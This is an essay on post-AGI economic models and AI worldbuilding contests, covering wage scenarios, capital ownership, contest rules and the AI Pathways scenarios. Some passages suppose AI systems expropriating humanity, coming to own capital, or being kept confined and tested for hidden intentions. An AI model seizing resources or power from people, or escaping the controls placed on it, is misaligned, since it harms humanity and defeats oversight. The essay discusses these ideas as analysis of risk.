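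Human beings cannot earn wages in this world. Hanson expects them to live on their investments, like retirees, whom we don't kill for their property, partly because that would shake the legal and financial systems everyone depends on. Caplan objected that the speed of ems makes this arrangement risky. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, and about a hundred generations passed in one human year, the chance would be around 40 per cent a year. The generations may not be independent, since a custom that has lasted fifty of them could be sturdier than a new one. Even so, Hanson's comparison with retirees covers a few decades of human time, while ems would have to maintain the custom for thousands of years of their own time.

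### After language models came first

Hanson expected the em economy to double many times before human-level AI software appeared, but offices began using language models before anyone had emulated a human brain. His claims about what would happen if emulations came first could still be true, but that order now looks less likely.

The claims that carry over best to AGI are those that depend only on cheap copying and competition. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same reasoning about wages to AGI. If the number of AI workers grows faster than the other things they need, each extra worker adds less and wages fall. The global supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge, slow project. Clans carry over in a weak form, since many copies of a few popular models do much of the work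 and share the same habits. The marriages, careers and retirements do not carry over, because Hanson derived them from human psychology. Language models learn from human writing, but that is no reason to expect them to follow the same patterns of life.

Ownership also changes. In Hanson's world, wages make up a larger share of income because ems do the work and most of them are paid for it. If a company owns the software instead, the income from the same work counts as a return on capital.

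### Four paths for wages

Economists have since applied the method to AI in general, with fewer steps and more equations. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking, and AGI arrives when they can do them all. The tasks complement one another, so finishing one is worth little if another remains undone.

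With the parameter values in their simulations, and one unit of labour, output while workers are still scarce comes to

Y = 0.5 ÷ (F²/K + (1 − F)²)

where F is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the stock of capital. The simulations start with F at 0.608 and K at 4.6, which gives an output of 2.14 and a wage of 1.40, about 66 per cent of output. Now let machines take over more tasks without adding any capital. By the time F reaches 0.82, output has risen to 2.80 but the wage has dropped to 0.50, which is what a unit of capital earns. People still do nearly a fifth of the tasks. But so many workers have crowded into those tasks that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

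New machines counter automation's downward pressure on wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. Wages rise or fall depending on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep pace |
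| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; output ends up growing 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | A big burst, followed by a long tail of harder tasks | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

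The five-year and twenty-year timelines come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might take that long. The 18 per cent growth rate follows directly from the model's parameters. It is half of what remains after subtracting a discount rate for impatience (0.04) and depreciation (0.1) from the productivity of capital (0.5), and the halving reflects people's reluctance to put off consumption. With a productivity of 0.3, growth would be 8 per cent. Korinek and Suh offer the simulations as illustrations, so the 18 per cent is not a prediction.

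Small changes to the premises can reverse the results. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and workers lose their scarcity value after 25 years. They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society might reserve for people even though machines could do them. Enough of these jobs could keep wages rising after AGI.

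### Who would own the machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts roughly where the two AGI scenarios end. It set off a long argument in the winter of 2025–26. Trammell and Patel assume full automation, meaning that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and even earn a lot, but nobody would need their work.

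The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without workers to hold them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this check on inequality because capital could be used without workers.

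Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 20 per cent a year. One spends half its income, so its fortune grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth, so its fortune grows by 18 per cent. After fifty years the thrifty family is about 33 times as rich, and wages have not risen to help the other catch up. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63. Trammell and Patel suggest something like 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns.

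Trammell and Patel concluded that a steep global tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates that conclusion from the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero. A reader can accept the claim about labour and still doubt the tax, because how well the tax would work depends on how fast equipment wears out, who ends up paying, and whether governments can cooperate. In response to a critic, Trammell and Patel added a note conceding that a consumption tax could also even out what people have left after tax, and that redistributing capital itself is necessary only to even out wealth and pre-tax income.

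Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complained that economists in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. The best example is in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, which praised the economics but had "close to zero trust" in it as a picture of the future because it kept too much of the present. The commenter argued that AIs might end up owning the capital, since they would understand new kinds of assets better than people. A state whose officials and soldiers were machines would also have less reason to respect people's property or votes. And AI might change people's preferences, which the essay treats as fixed. This objection applies to the whole method, because holding social science constant means assuming that courts, governments and human wants stay much as they are. That may be a bigger assumption than those about the technology.

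The same difficulty arose at an expert workshop on life after AGI in July 2025, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued from historical cases that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Anna Yelizarova, by then at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing the gains from AI, presented scenario planning on where wealth might concentrate. Because she based it on empirical evidence about the present, it is tied to current patterns of ownership as well as to the data. Duvenaud, one of the organisers, wished he and his colleagues had pushed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible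 ones.

### Working harder in the meantime

Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, deals with the decades before any such end state. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) assumes very powerful AI but doubts that AGI is a well-defined point. He expects people to spend a long time rebuilding almost every institution, because they are slow to adapt, as they were with electricity. He also expects them to suffer from too much meaning in their lives rather than too little.

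Cowen's most interesting deduction is that young people will work harder after AGI, whereas most scenarios have people working less. He points out that somebody who masters AI at 18 gets a lead over somebody who starts at 23, which raises the reward for working hard early. Leisure comes later, in a long retirement. This is the opposite of what economists usually expect, which is that people will spread work and rest fairly evenly over their lives.

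He also expects plenty of jobs. People will gather data that AI systems lack and serve as subjects in experiments, because regulators will want drugs tested on people even when they trust the simulations. Americans will move abroad to help other countries adapt AI to local wishes, because Peruvians, for example, will want a person to listen to their concerns. Some of his figures are plainly guesses, such as his estimate that 2 per cent of people will use AI to write their own sacred books. But his account is closer to ordinary life than those of Korinek and Suh or Trammell and Patel.

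Cowen and Hanson both reason as economists, but people still have jobs in Cowen's scenario and not in Hanson's. Cowen assumes that customers and regulators will go on wanting a human being for its own sake, so much of his economy would consist of nostalgic jobs. Hanson assumes that buyers mostly care about output and price. Deduction can't settle which of them is right, but evidence might. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself without human labour. For now, he and Patel cite a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of machines that could do all human work at 25 per cent by 2058. Even if such machines arrive by then, the Peruvians in Cowen's scenario may still want to deal with a person.

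## Worldbuilding contests and prizes

In a worldbuilding contest, the organiser fixes the outcome and the entrants invent a history that leads to it. Hanson and the economists who followed him instead fixed their premises and had to accept whatever society resulted.

The Future of Life Institute ran the best-known contest of this kind in 2022. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* lists seven ground rules:

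- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector of the economy after another.
- The US, the EU and China have kept up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

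Entrants did not have to choose the most probable future that fitted these rules. It only had to be plausible and somewhere they would like to live. They did have to describe it in detail, and an entry had four parts:

- A timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for each year. The institute marked down entries with gaps and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten years.
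- Two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following somebody through a day in 2045.
- Answers to 14 prompts, most of them in under 250 words.
- An original piece of art, music or video.

Future of Life Institute staff published the prompts in a launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several were about AI. Entrants had to explain how AGI had stayed under control, whether one system was far more powerful than the rest, and how the world had avoided an arms race. Other prompts required more specific answers, such as the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent, or which human rights Americans enjoyed less than in 2022.

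This amount of detail is probably the best thing about the contest. Deciding how long the poor live, and then writing a story in which one of them goes to the doctor, takes more thought than writing that AI has cured most diseases. Aguirre gave the example of a character who gets into a self-driving car. The writer then has to decide who owns the car, and whether it spies on a passenger who has been drinking.

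First prize was $20,000. There were also two second prizes of $10,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000, and the judges could award up to five more prizes of $2,000 to any entries they liked. Larger teams received more, with a team of five getting double, and the total prize money could reach $100,000. The judges chose 20 finalists from 144 teams, which had 352 members in 44 countries. The institute then published the finalists' worlds and invited public comments for a month, which the judges considered in the final ranking.

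### Four winning worlds

The first prize went to *To Light*, by Mako Yass, a programmer and self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland who worked alone. He discussed it in the life extension episode of *Imagine*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about eight of the entries. In the 2045 he imagines, drones shaped like doves hand out Brightmoss, a living medicine designed by AI that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can also move their minds into a stronger and more flexible form, and some of them leave to build enormous structures around the sun. Everybody owns an equal share of the resources humanity can reach. A small minority refuse the medicine and live in simpler communities, and much of the remaining drama comes from other people's efforts to persuade them not to die.

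AGI is safe in *To Light* because researchers have tests that reveal what an AI system intends and expects before they release it. A team might report, for example, that its new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. Yass hoped that such a shock would push governments into a global alliance, whose best thinkers would build a safe AGI together in a secure virtual workplace. This scenario depends mostly on the tests. Someone who could reliably read a powerful system's intentions would already have solved much of the problem, and Yass's entry doesn't explain how to do this. A frightened government might also race to build AGI first instead of joining an alliance.

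*Core Central*, written by seven researchers from two Cambridge centres, shared second place. A summary in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) uses its original name, Meraki. Its AGI is a supercomputer under Antarctica that directs a hierarchy of continental and regional "Cores". Most people rarely notice it and deal instead with Avatars, cheerful and often embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. Most people don't need to work, so they study, take up hobbies or look for fulfilment elsewhere. By the end of the timeline, the countries are about to vote on merging into a single world state, which would end the balance of power set out in the contest's ground rules.

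The *Core Central* team attributed the safety of its AGI mainly to a large increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s. A United Nations agency, staffed by humans and Avatars, also checks that the system respects the values of many cultures. But an AI system founded the agency, and the Avatars take instructions from the Cores, which they are supposed to inspect. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on the entry, one of the authors accepted that such a centralised structure could turn totalitarian, and hoped that people and AI would keep each other in check.

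A team of three in Nairobi won a third prize with *Digital Nations*. In this scenario, rising seas drive most Tongans abroad, and the United Nations recognises Tonga as a state without land. Other communities want the same status, and by 2045 there are many digital nations, though probably fewer than 200 with real power. They can issue passports and currencies, and a person can belong to several and leave any of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on the entry, its AIs are "digital persons", modelled on biological brains. People raise them in digital nurseries instead of training them on data, and they mostly grow up fond of humanity. Some establish their own nations. A loving upbringing doesn't always work, even for human children. This way of making AGI safe also depends on the AIs having something like a human childhood, so it has the same weakness as Hanson's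 sociology of ems.

*Hall of Mirrors*, another third-prize winner, is the funniest and gloomiest of the four. Its main author was Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In its scenario, AI has split people into media bubbles, and they can't agree on what is real. In America only Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart can still organise anything large. The Taliban run a luxury war-themed amusement park. Office workers keep their jobs although machines could do them, spend the day on office politics, and recover with AI therapists' help.

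The one true AGI in *Hall of Mirrors*, Siren, belongs to DeepMind, which keeps it under heavy guard. Siren composes music and has written a few books on carefully chosen topics. DeepMind screens people before they hear the music and monitors them afterwards. Vassar thought that letting Siren have more than a tiny effect on the world would end the world almost at once. His team therefore included an AGI, as the rules required, but kept it confined, and less capable systems do nearly everything that happens in their 2045.

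### Rules that guarantee success

In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on *Hall of Mirrors*, Vassar called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would come much more slowly. He also thought it more than 70 per cent likely, and maybe more than 80, that the society he described would fall apart well before the point reached in the story.

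The institute's ground rules required that AGI exist by 2040 and that everything had gone well, which excluded the future Vassar found most believable. He reasonably responded by assuming several pieces of good luck, leaving out anything he thought less than about 10 per cent likely. The success of AGI in *Hall of Mirrors* is no evidence that AGI can succeed, because the institute's rules required it.

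The same is true of every entry, and the distortion goes beyond optimism. Suppose that making AGI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that things turn out well in 30 per cent of the easy worlds and 2 per cent of the hard ones. About 94 per cent of the good outcomes will then be in easy worlds. Entrants who tried to describe a typical good outcome would nearly always assume that safety was easy, and a government that read all 144 entries would learn very little about what to do if it is hard.

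A commenter on the launch post made this objection using COVID as an example. People asked in January 2020 for optimistic stories about the pandemic, the commenter argued, would have described a less infectious and less deadly virus, and masks and vaccines that worked better than the real ones. Officials who planned from those stories might choose lockdowns strict enough to wreck the economy but too weak to stop the virus. The commenter wanted judges to penalise entries that played on "easy mode" by assuming away facts nobody can change. Entrants could still propose actions that were very hard to carry out.

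One of the organisers largely agreed, writing that what mattered was how things could turn out well through people's choices rather than luck, and said they would consider adjusting the rules. Jackson Wagner, who had defended the contest in the same thread, later entered it and became a finalist with a world where prediction markets and other new institutions help governments make wiser decisions about AI. He admitted that he had made the adoption of those institutions look effortless, when in reality it would be very unlikely. He hoped the story would inspire people to make the effort.

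Other commenters said that the rules contradicted each other. They argued that if superintelligence follows AGI within a couple of years, as some of them strongly expected, then five years after AGI the economy would not be changing sector by sector, and there would not be much of a balance of power between the US, the EU and China. The organiser replied that they had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", with one thing changed at a time. They pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave about a 20 per cent chance of a takeoff lasting more than five years, though that still left about an 80 per cent chance of the faster takeoffs that the rules excluded.

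A story can satisfy the rules without a miracle. One commenter used a definition of slow takeoff like Christiano's, except that the economy doubles over eight years, growing about 9 per cent a year on average, before it first doubles over two. If AGI is whatever AI exists halfway through the eight-year doubling, the two-year doubling begins four years later and ends six years later. A story set five years after AGI would then take place just before the strangest changes. A sceptic replied that even this much growth would throw geopolitics into disorder. Another commenter imagined a superintelligence that released inventions slowly, to spare people the shock, and left many decisions to the old powers because people still wanted them to matter. This would comply with all seven rules, although the balance of power would be only ceremonial.

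Yass said he entered mainly because he had read about how impossible the rules were. He thought the critics had a good point but that their argument had holes. A hard constraint can produce inventive answers, and the four winners disagree about almost everything, including whether there should be one AGI or many. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, recommended other entries, including a four-page comic about a utopia governed by people chosen by lot, where AI lets humans talk to animals. He was surprised by how gloomy many of the stories were about big corporations and the climate. Few were gloomy about alignment, and many of the authors didn't seem to know it was a difficult problem.

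### Prizes for fear and prizes for hope

In 2022 the institute complained that the media show almost nothing but dystopias. Two years later it paid people to make frightening things. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) contest asked for creative work in any medium that answered the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Nine judges scored the entries on three criteria:

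- how well they conveyed the risks to their chosen audience, which mattered most
- whether they were scientifically accurate and plausible
- whether they could reach many people in many settings

The reading list included arguments that superintelligence is not dangerous, so that entrants could reply to sceptical audiences.

More than 180 entries arrived between May and August. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, but the judges liked one film, *Writing Doom* by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd, so much that the institute added a grand prize of $20,000. In the film, the writers of a television series have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out why it would be a villain. The other winners were a set of magazine covers from the future, an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio,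 an explanatory video by two young science communicators, a story about a president's mysterious Great Plan, and a graphic novel set on a spaceship returning from Mars.

The judges' published comments are mostly about craft. One lost interest during an animated guide that ran for an hour and twenty minutes. Another enjoyed a video game about running an AI company but was puzzled that nearly every technical advance seemed to lower the score for benefit to humanity. The brief may explain this, since entrants knew that conveying danger counted most, much as the entrants of 2022 knew that the world had to turn out well. The same organisation asked for different things in 2022 and 2024, so the bleaker winning entries in 2024 don't show that opinion had darkened.

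The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, returned to hopeful futures with a worldbuilding challenge run by its Existential Hope programme and also set in 2045. The second-place world, *Rising Choir*, has AI and robots in everyday life and personal care, and a system called V.O.I.C.E. that changes how people communicate and take part in democracy. Foresight's contest for 2026 is the AI Futures Challenge.

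By far the largest prize is the Future Vision XPRIZE, for films about optimistic futures that technology has made possible. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, announced it with up to $3.5 million in awards. According to Observer, he grew up on *Star Trek* and wanted a modern equivalent for young people. Entrants had from 9 March to 15 August 2026 to submit a three-minute trailer. They could use AI for anything except writing the script, because Diamandis wanted the films to have "human spirit and purpose". Under the terms, the winner would receive $2.5 million towards making a feature film and $100,000 in cash, and four runners-up would receive $100,000 each. About 1,000 people had applied when Observer spoke to Diamandis, and he thought the number could reach 5,000 or even 10,000. Google, a partner in the prize, published the winning trailer on 28 September in *The Gifted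 wins Future Vision XPRIZE* (2026).

A three-minute trailer is a much weaker test of a world than the institute's form was. A filmmaker can show a city where nobody grows old without explaining who paid for the treatment or what happened in 2034. But a trailer can reach people who would never read a timeline with about seventy entries. Diamandis planned to put all the trailers on YouTube and "flood" it with positive visions.

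### Who pays for the optimism

The backers of the Future Vision XPRIZE include Google, which sells AI; Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce; and Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They stand to gain if the public becomes less afraid of AI, so it is natural to suspect that they are funding the prize to promote optimism. Diamandis is open about the aim. He told Observer that fear of AI was growing and would lead to serious social unrest, and that optimistic films were essential to turn public attitudes away from fear and backlash.

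He answers the suspicion by saying that the balance is already wrong. Hollywood has spent decades making films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, and he asks why anyone would want to live in the future they show. That's a fair point about films, and *Star Trek* did inspire him to start companies. But he assumes the fear is mistaken. If some of it is justified, calming people would make them less likely to demand precautions, and the sponsors are badly placed to judge how much is justified. The brief also asks for futures that technology has improved, so an entry describing a happy 2045 in which people had decided to do without some of the technology would presumably start at a disadvantage.

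The Future of Life Institute sells no AI products and spends much of its time warning about them, but it faced a similar accusation. One commenter on the contest's launch post agreed with the label "pure propaganda" because the rules demanded futures that were familiar as well as good. The commenter argued that a truly good future would frighten us, as our own time would have frightened Benjamin Franklin. The institute lent the accusation some support by listing an update to its "messaging strategy" among the contest's four goals. Its staff had found that vivid warnings can make people oppose a technology outright, and they wanted to pair those warnings with positive messages.

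The institute answered that it was not pushing any particular future. Yelizarova said it was collecting suggestions about how to overcome big problems, and each podcast episode comes with a notice that the institute doesn't endorse the ideas in it. The organisers also described the contest as the first step in a programme that would try other sets of assumptions. The institute's defence is better than Diamandis's, because the winners include worlds as unflattering as *Hall of Mirrors*. One *Core Central* author thought that optimism had a bad reputation because of its association with Silicon Valley libertarians, who tend to offer a single vision, and wanted a wider choice of hopeful futures. More varied sponsors would probably do more than disclaimers to widen that choice.

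### From a prize to a policy

A contest is a good way to collect ideas, and the results show which ideas a particular panel liked, but they are poor evidence of what the public wants. The 352 entrants in 2022 were self-selected, and they needed free time and someone who could make a piece of art or music. Several readers of the launch post said the art or music requirement put them off. The public could comment only on the 20 worlds the judges had already picked.

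The institute also hoped to find collaborators outside its usual circle. The contest reached 44 countries, but the leading winners were close to that circle. The *Core Central* team came from research centres that study AI and existential risk, and Vassar had run an organisation devoted to the dangers of AI. Conrad Whitaker of the *Digital Nations* team, in Nairobi, found out about the contest after reading books by Tegmark, the institute's co-founder.

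The organisers hoped, among other things, for policy ideas they could investigate and perhaps campaign for. No government or organisation appears to have taken up a proposal from a winning world so far. The closest case is a coincidence. Less than a year after the institute named its winners, Tuvalu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, announced that it would become the world's first digital nation and began to preserve its land in digital form. The *Digital Nations* team, responding to the same threat, had written almost exactly that about Tonga. They had not heard of Tuvalu's plan when they entered, and nothing suggests that anyone in Tuvalu had read their entry.

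Better evidence comes from an earlier event, the institute's 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit, where 40 or 50 people built worlds together under similar ground rules and played the parts of people living in them. According to Aguirre, they came up with the idea of AI assistants that would have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does for a client, and could not secretly work for another company. He said the idea had led to two published papers, and he doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of it otherwise.

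## The existential hope programme and AI Pathways

The name of the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme comes from a four-page philosophy paper. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tried to fix the definition of existential risk, and their fix also gave them a definition of its opposite.

Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it is unclear whether Bostrom's definition covers the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed using expected value instead, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. Under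 their definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. An existential eucatastrophe is an event that greatly increases expected value, and existential hope is the chance of such an event. The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

Suppose the future is worth 50 on some scale before the regime takes over. Under the regime, there is a 10 per cent chance of escape, after which the future would be worth 50 again. Without escape, it is worth nothing.

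| Event | Expected value afterwards | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Catastrophe |
| People escape | 50 | Eucatastrophe |
| Or escape becomes impossible | 0 | Second catastrophe |

The existential hope under the regime is the 10 per cent chance of escape. Escaping only restores what people had before, so a eucatastrophe doesn't have to lead to paradise. It does have to be unlikely, though. If escape had been 90 per cent likely, expected value under the regime would have been 45, and escaping would have added only 5. If no future has negative value, an event that multiplies expected value by ten can have had at most a 10 per cent chance of happening. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future.

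In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves points out that the term is hard to define precisely, partly because bad news can lower our estimate of how good the future will be without doing any damage, as when astronomers spot an asteroid. Greaves tentatively favours a method called "imaging", which involves asking roughly how things would go if the event happened and the world otherwise stayed as similar as possible. This method classes the asteroid, rather than its sighting, as the catastrophe.

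Existential hope in this sense is much more demanding than ordinary hopefulness. A cure for arthritis would be wonderful, but it might hardly change the expected value of the next million years. Foresight has used the phrase more loosely, for almost any good future that seems possible.

### From a reading list to a course

The programme began as a website. Moore (2018) describes ExistentialHope.com as a set of reading lists with suggestions for action, in documents that anyone could comment on. Its founder, Allison Duettmann, wanted to replace fatalism about doomsday with "intelligent optimism". The Foresight Institute now says the programme aims to collect positive and possible scenarios so that more people commit to a brighter future.

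In February 2023 Foresight held an Existential Hope Day in San Francisco, where Ord and Robin Hanson spoke. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) summarises six scenarios that the participants wrote. In Flying Cows, people ride flying electric bikes over the countryside among drone birds. Good Singularity has a basic income, a "true truth system" and a singularity that advances "at an optimum rate". It lists a higher approval rating for Congress as one early sign of progress. Human-AI Partnership mentions AGI by name and describes a "Pareto-optimal utopia where everyone benefits". An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which can be true even when one person owns everything, so the participants probably meant something much stronger.

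These summaries are pleasant but contain few mechanisms, perhaps inevitably after a single day. Foresight's courses give people more time. An early one covered "the world of 2045", and in 2025 Foresight launched a free online course, *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, learners use worldbuilding and backcasting to design their own scenarios for 2035. elte, who announced the course on the Effective Altruism Forum, said it would probably offer few new ideas to people already worried about AI. It was meant for newcomers, especially those outside technical fields.

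Backcasting is most useful when it produces a deadline. Suppose a learner wants every adult in 2035 to receive $1,000 a year from a public fund that earns 4 per cent. The fund then needs $25,000 per adult. Ignoring investment growth, a government that starts in 2027 can reach that amount with eight yearly payments of $3,125 per adult. If it waits until 2033, it has to make two payments of $12,500 instead, which gives the learner a reason to care about the 2027 budget.

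Foresight also supports seven Existential Hope fellows each year and gives prizes, including through the AI Futures Challenge. Existential Hope is offering $10,000 for the best meme, short video or other brief piece about a realistic, hopeful future, submitted by 1 November 2026. The judging treats "Optimism & accuracy" as a single criterion, although the two can conflict.

### Two paths to 2035

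The programme's most substantial work on AI is the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, published in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios, which run to 2035, and consulted 26 people, 13 on each scenario. The Foresight Institute calls the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had already used the name *AI Pathways* for a separate project with four scenarios set in 2030.

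In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that people can control. These systems are often narrow in scope, with limited ability to act on their own. They speed up science and other work, while people still make the judgements. The idea is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. This requires developers to focus on tools and hold back from building general-purpose agents.

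Citizens also receive dividends from national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories. Petrini and Erkers accept that poverty would remain a problem. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post expected that automating office work would raise demand for physical jobs and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots filled those jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, displaced workers who crowd into the remaining tasks can push wages down. The robots also make the label harder to apply. A person can't approve every movement in an automated factory, so the limits on its AI would have to apply mainly to the goals it can pursue and the range of things it can do.

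The other scenario builds on d/acc, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and was one of the people consulted. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligent AI could bring doom or permanently disempower people. He therefore wants to speed up technology while favouring kinds that help people defend themselves over kinds that help them do harm.

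Petrini and Erkers illustrate this with electricity, food and careers. Neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that trade with the national grid on ordinary days and disconnect from it in a blackout. Container farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, prediction markets, open-source projects and commercial work. Cheaper equipment and new sources of revenue for local systems make all this possible. The most successful projects sell services to the grid instead of trying to operate without it.

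The commenter on the launch post liked that last point but thought some of the details were unrealistic, objecting that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' electricity, farms under artificial light are very inefficient, and most scientists would rather specialise. The first objection is probably the most serious. A household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day needs 90 for a three-day blackout. The battery's owner can earn money from the capacity used every day, but the part reserved for the third day of a rare blackout earns almost nothing. Trading with the grid might therefore pay for a few hours of backup, and somebody would have to pay for the rest. Petrini and Erkers acknowledge the likely result, which they call "resilience inequality". Rich communities can afford backup for several days, while poorer ones remain vulnerable when the grid fails.

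The two scenarios are also in tension, because keeping AI systems as tools requires somebody with the power to stop a company from building an agent, whereas d/acc spreads power out. Erkers discusses combining them in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). A combination would have to settle who enforces the limits and how to tell defence from attack. Telling them apart is hard when the same software can help people find security flaws either to fix or to exploit them.

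Foresight and Metaculus turned milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions, with $5,000 for the eight people who wrote the best comments. The prize closed in November 2025, and forecasters can answer the questions until 2030, five years before the scenarios end. The answers will be weaker evidence about the scenarios than about the individual milestones. Suppose somebody gives the d/acc scenario a 10 per cent chance, and thinks a milestone is 60 per cent likely in that scenario and 50 per cent likely otherwise. If the milestone is reached, their estimate for the scenario should rise only to about 12 per cent.

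### Whether these worlds are post-AGI

The two AI Pathways scenarios, Tool AI and d/acc, are not strictly post-AGI worlds, because a post-AGI world is one that AGI has had time to change. The Future of Life Institute presents both as alternatives to the race towards AGI. The Tool AI scenario avoids AGI by design. The d/acc scenario is less clear-cut, since a principle about which technologies to favour doesn't by itself rule out building AGI one day.

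Tool AI may only postpone AGI. Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future "at least for the near term". The commenter found this surprising, because a ban on AI agents had received one of 39 votes in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. The person who had posted the announcement replied that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution, after which a better-prepared society could build AGI, and that they might have reacted differently to being locked into Tool AI forever. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* similarly argues for closing the way to uncontrollable AGI "at least for a while" and building other kinds of AI and the institutions to manage them.

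On this view, the scenarios describe the world as it would be when AGI later arrived. A country whose citizens already owned a share of the machines would be in a much better position once those machines could do everything. This is close to what Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant by seeking existential hope, which included steering towards a world well prepared for whatever comes. Cotton-Barratt was consulted on the Tool AI scenario.

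A Tool AI interim would be hard to sustain. LessWrong's *Tool AI* lists arguments over this going back to 2012. The basic objection is that agents are more useful. If one firm's AI recommends orders for a manager to approve and a rival's AI places them itself, the rival will be quicker and need fewer managers. A short program can also turn a tool into an agent by carrying out its recommendations and feeding them back to it. Leading developers have kept building more capable agents since *AI Pathways* appeared, so a Tool AI future would now have to begin with them changing course.

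stdm, in *AI in 2035*, reaches a hopeful world without any such restraint, by assuming that imminent AGI is very unlikely for technical reasons. That makes a good outcome much easier. Petrini and Erkers, by contrast, have people choose to hold back, which at least shows readers what they would have to do.

### The case for describing good futures

*AI 2040* is another normative scenario, and the argument for writing such things usually goes like this:

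- People steer better towards a goal that somebody has described.
- Few descriptions of good futures with AI exist.
- Describing more of them will therefore help.

The Future of Life Institute says hopeful stories give people direction and prompt them to act, and stdm quotes the saying that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine". The saying is not literally true, since doctors eradicated smallpox without first describing daily life in a world without it. A description is more useful when people have to choose between several goals, as they do with AI. An essay in Prospect argues that much of the discussion leaves out choice, beginning with the choice between AGI and AI designed as a tool for people.

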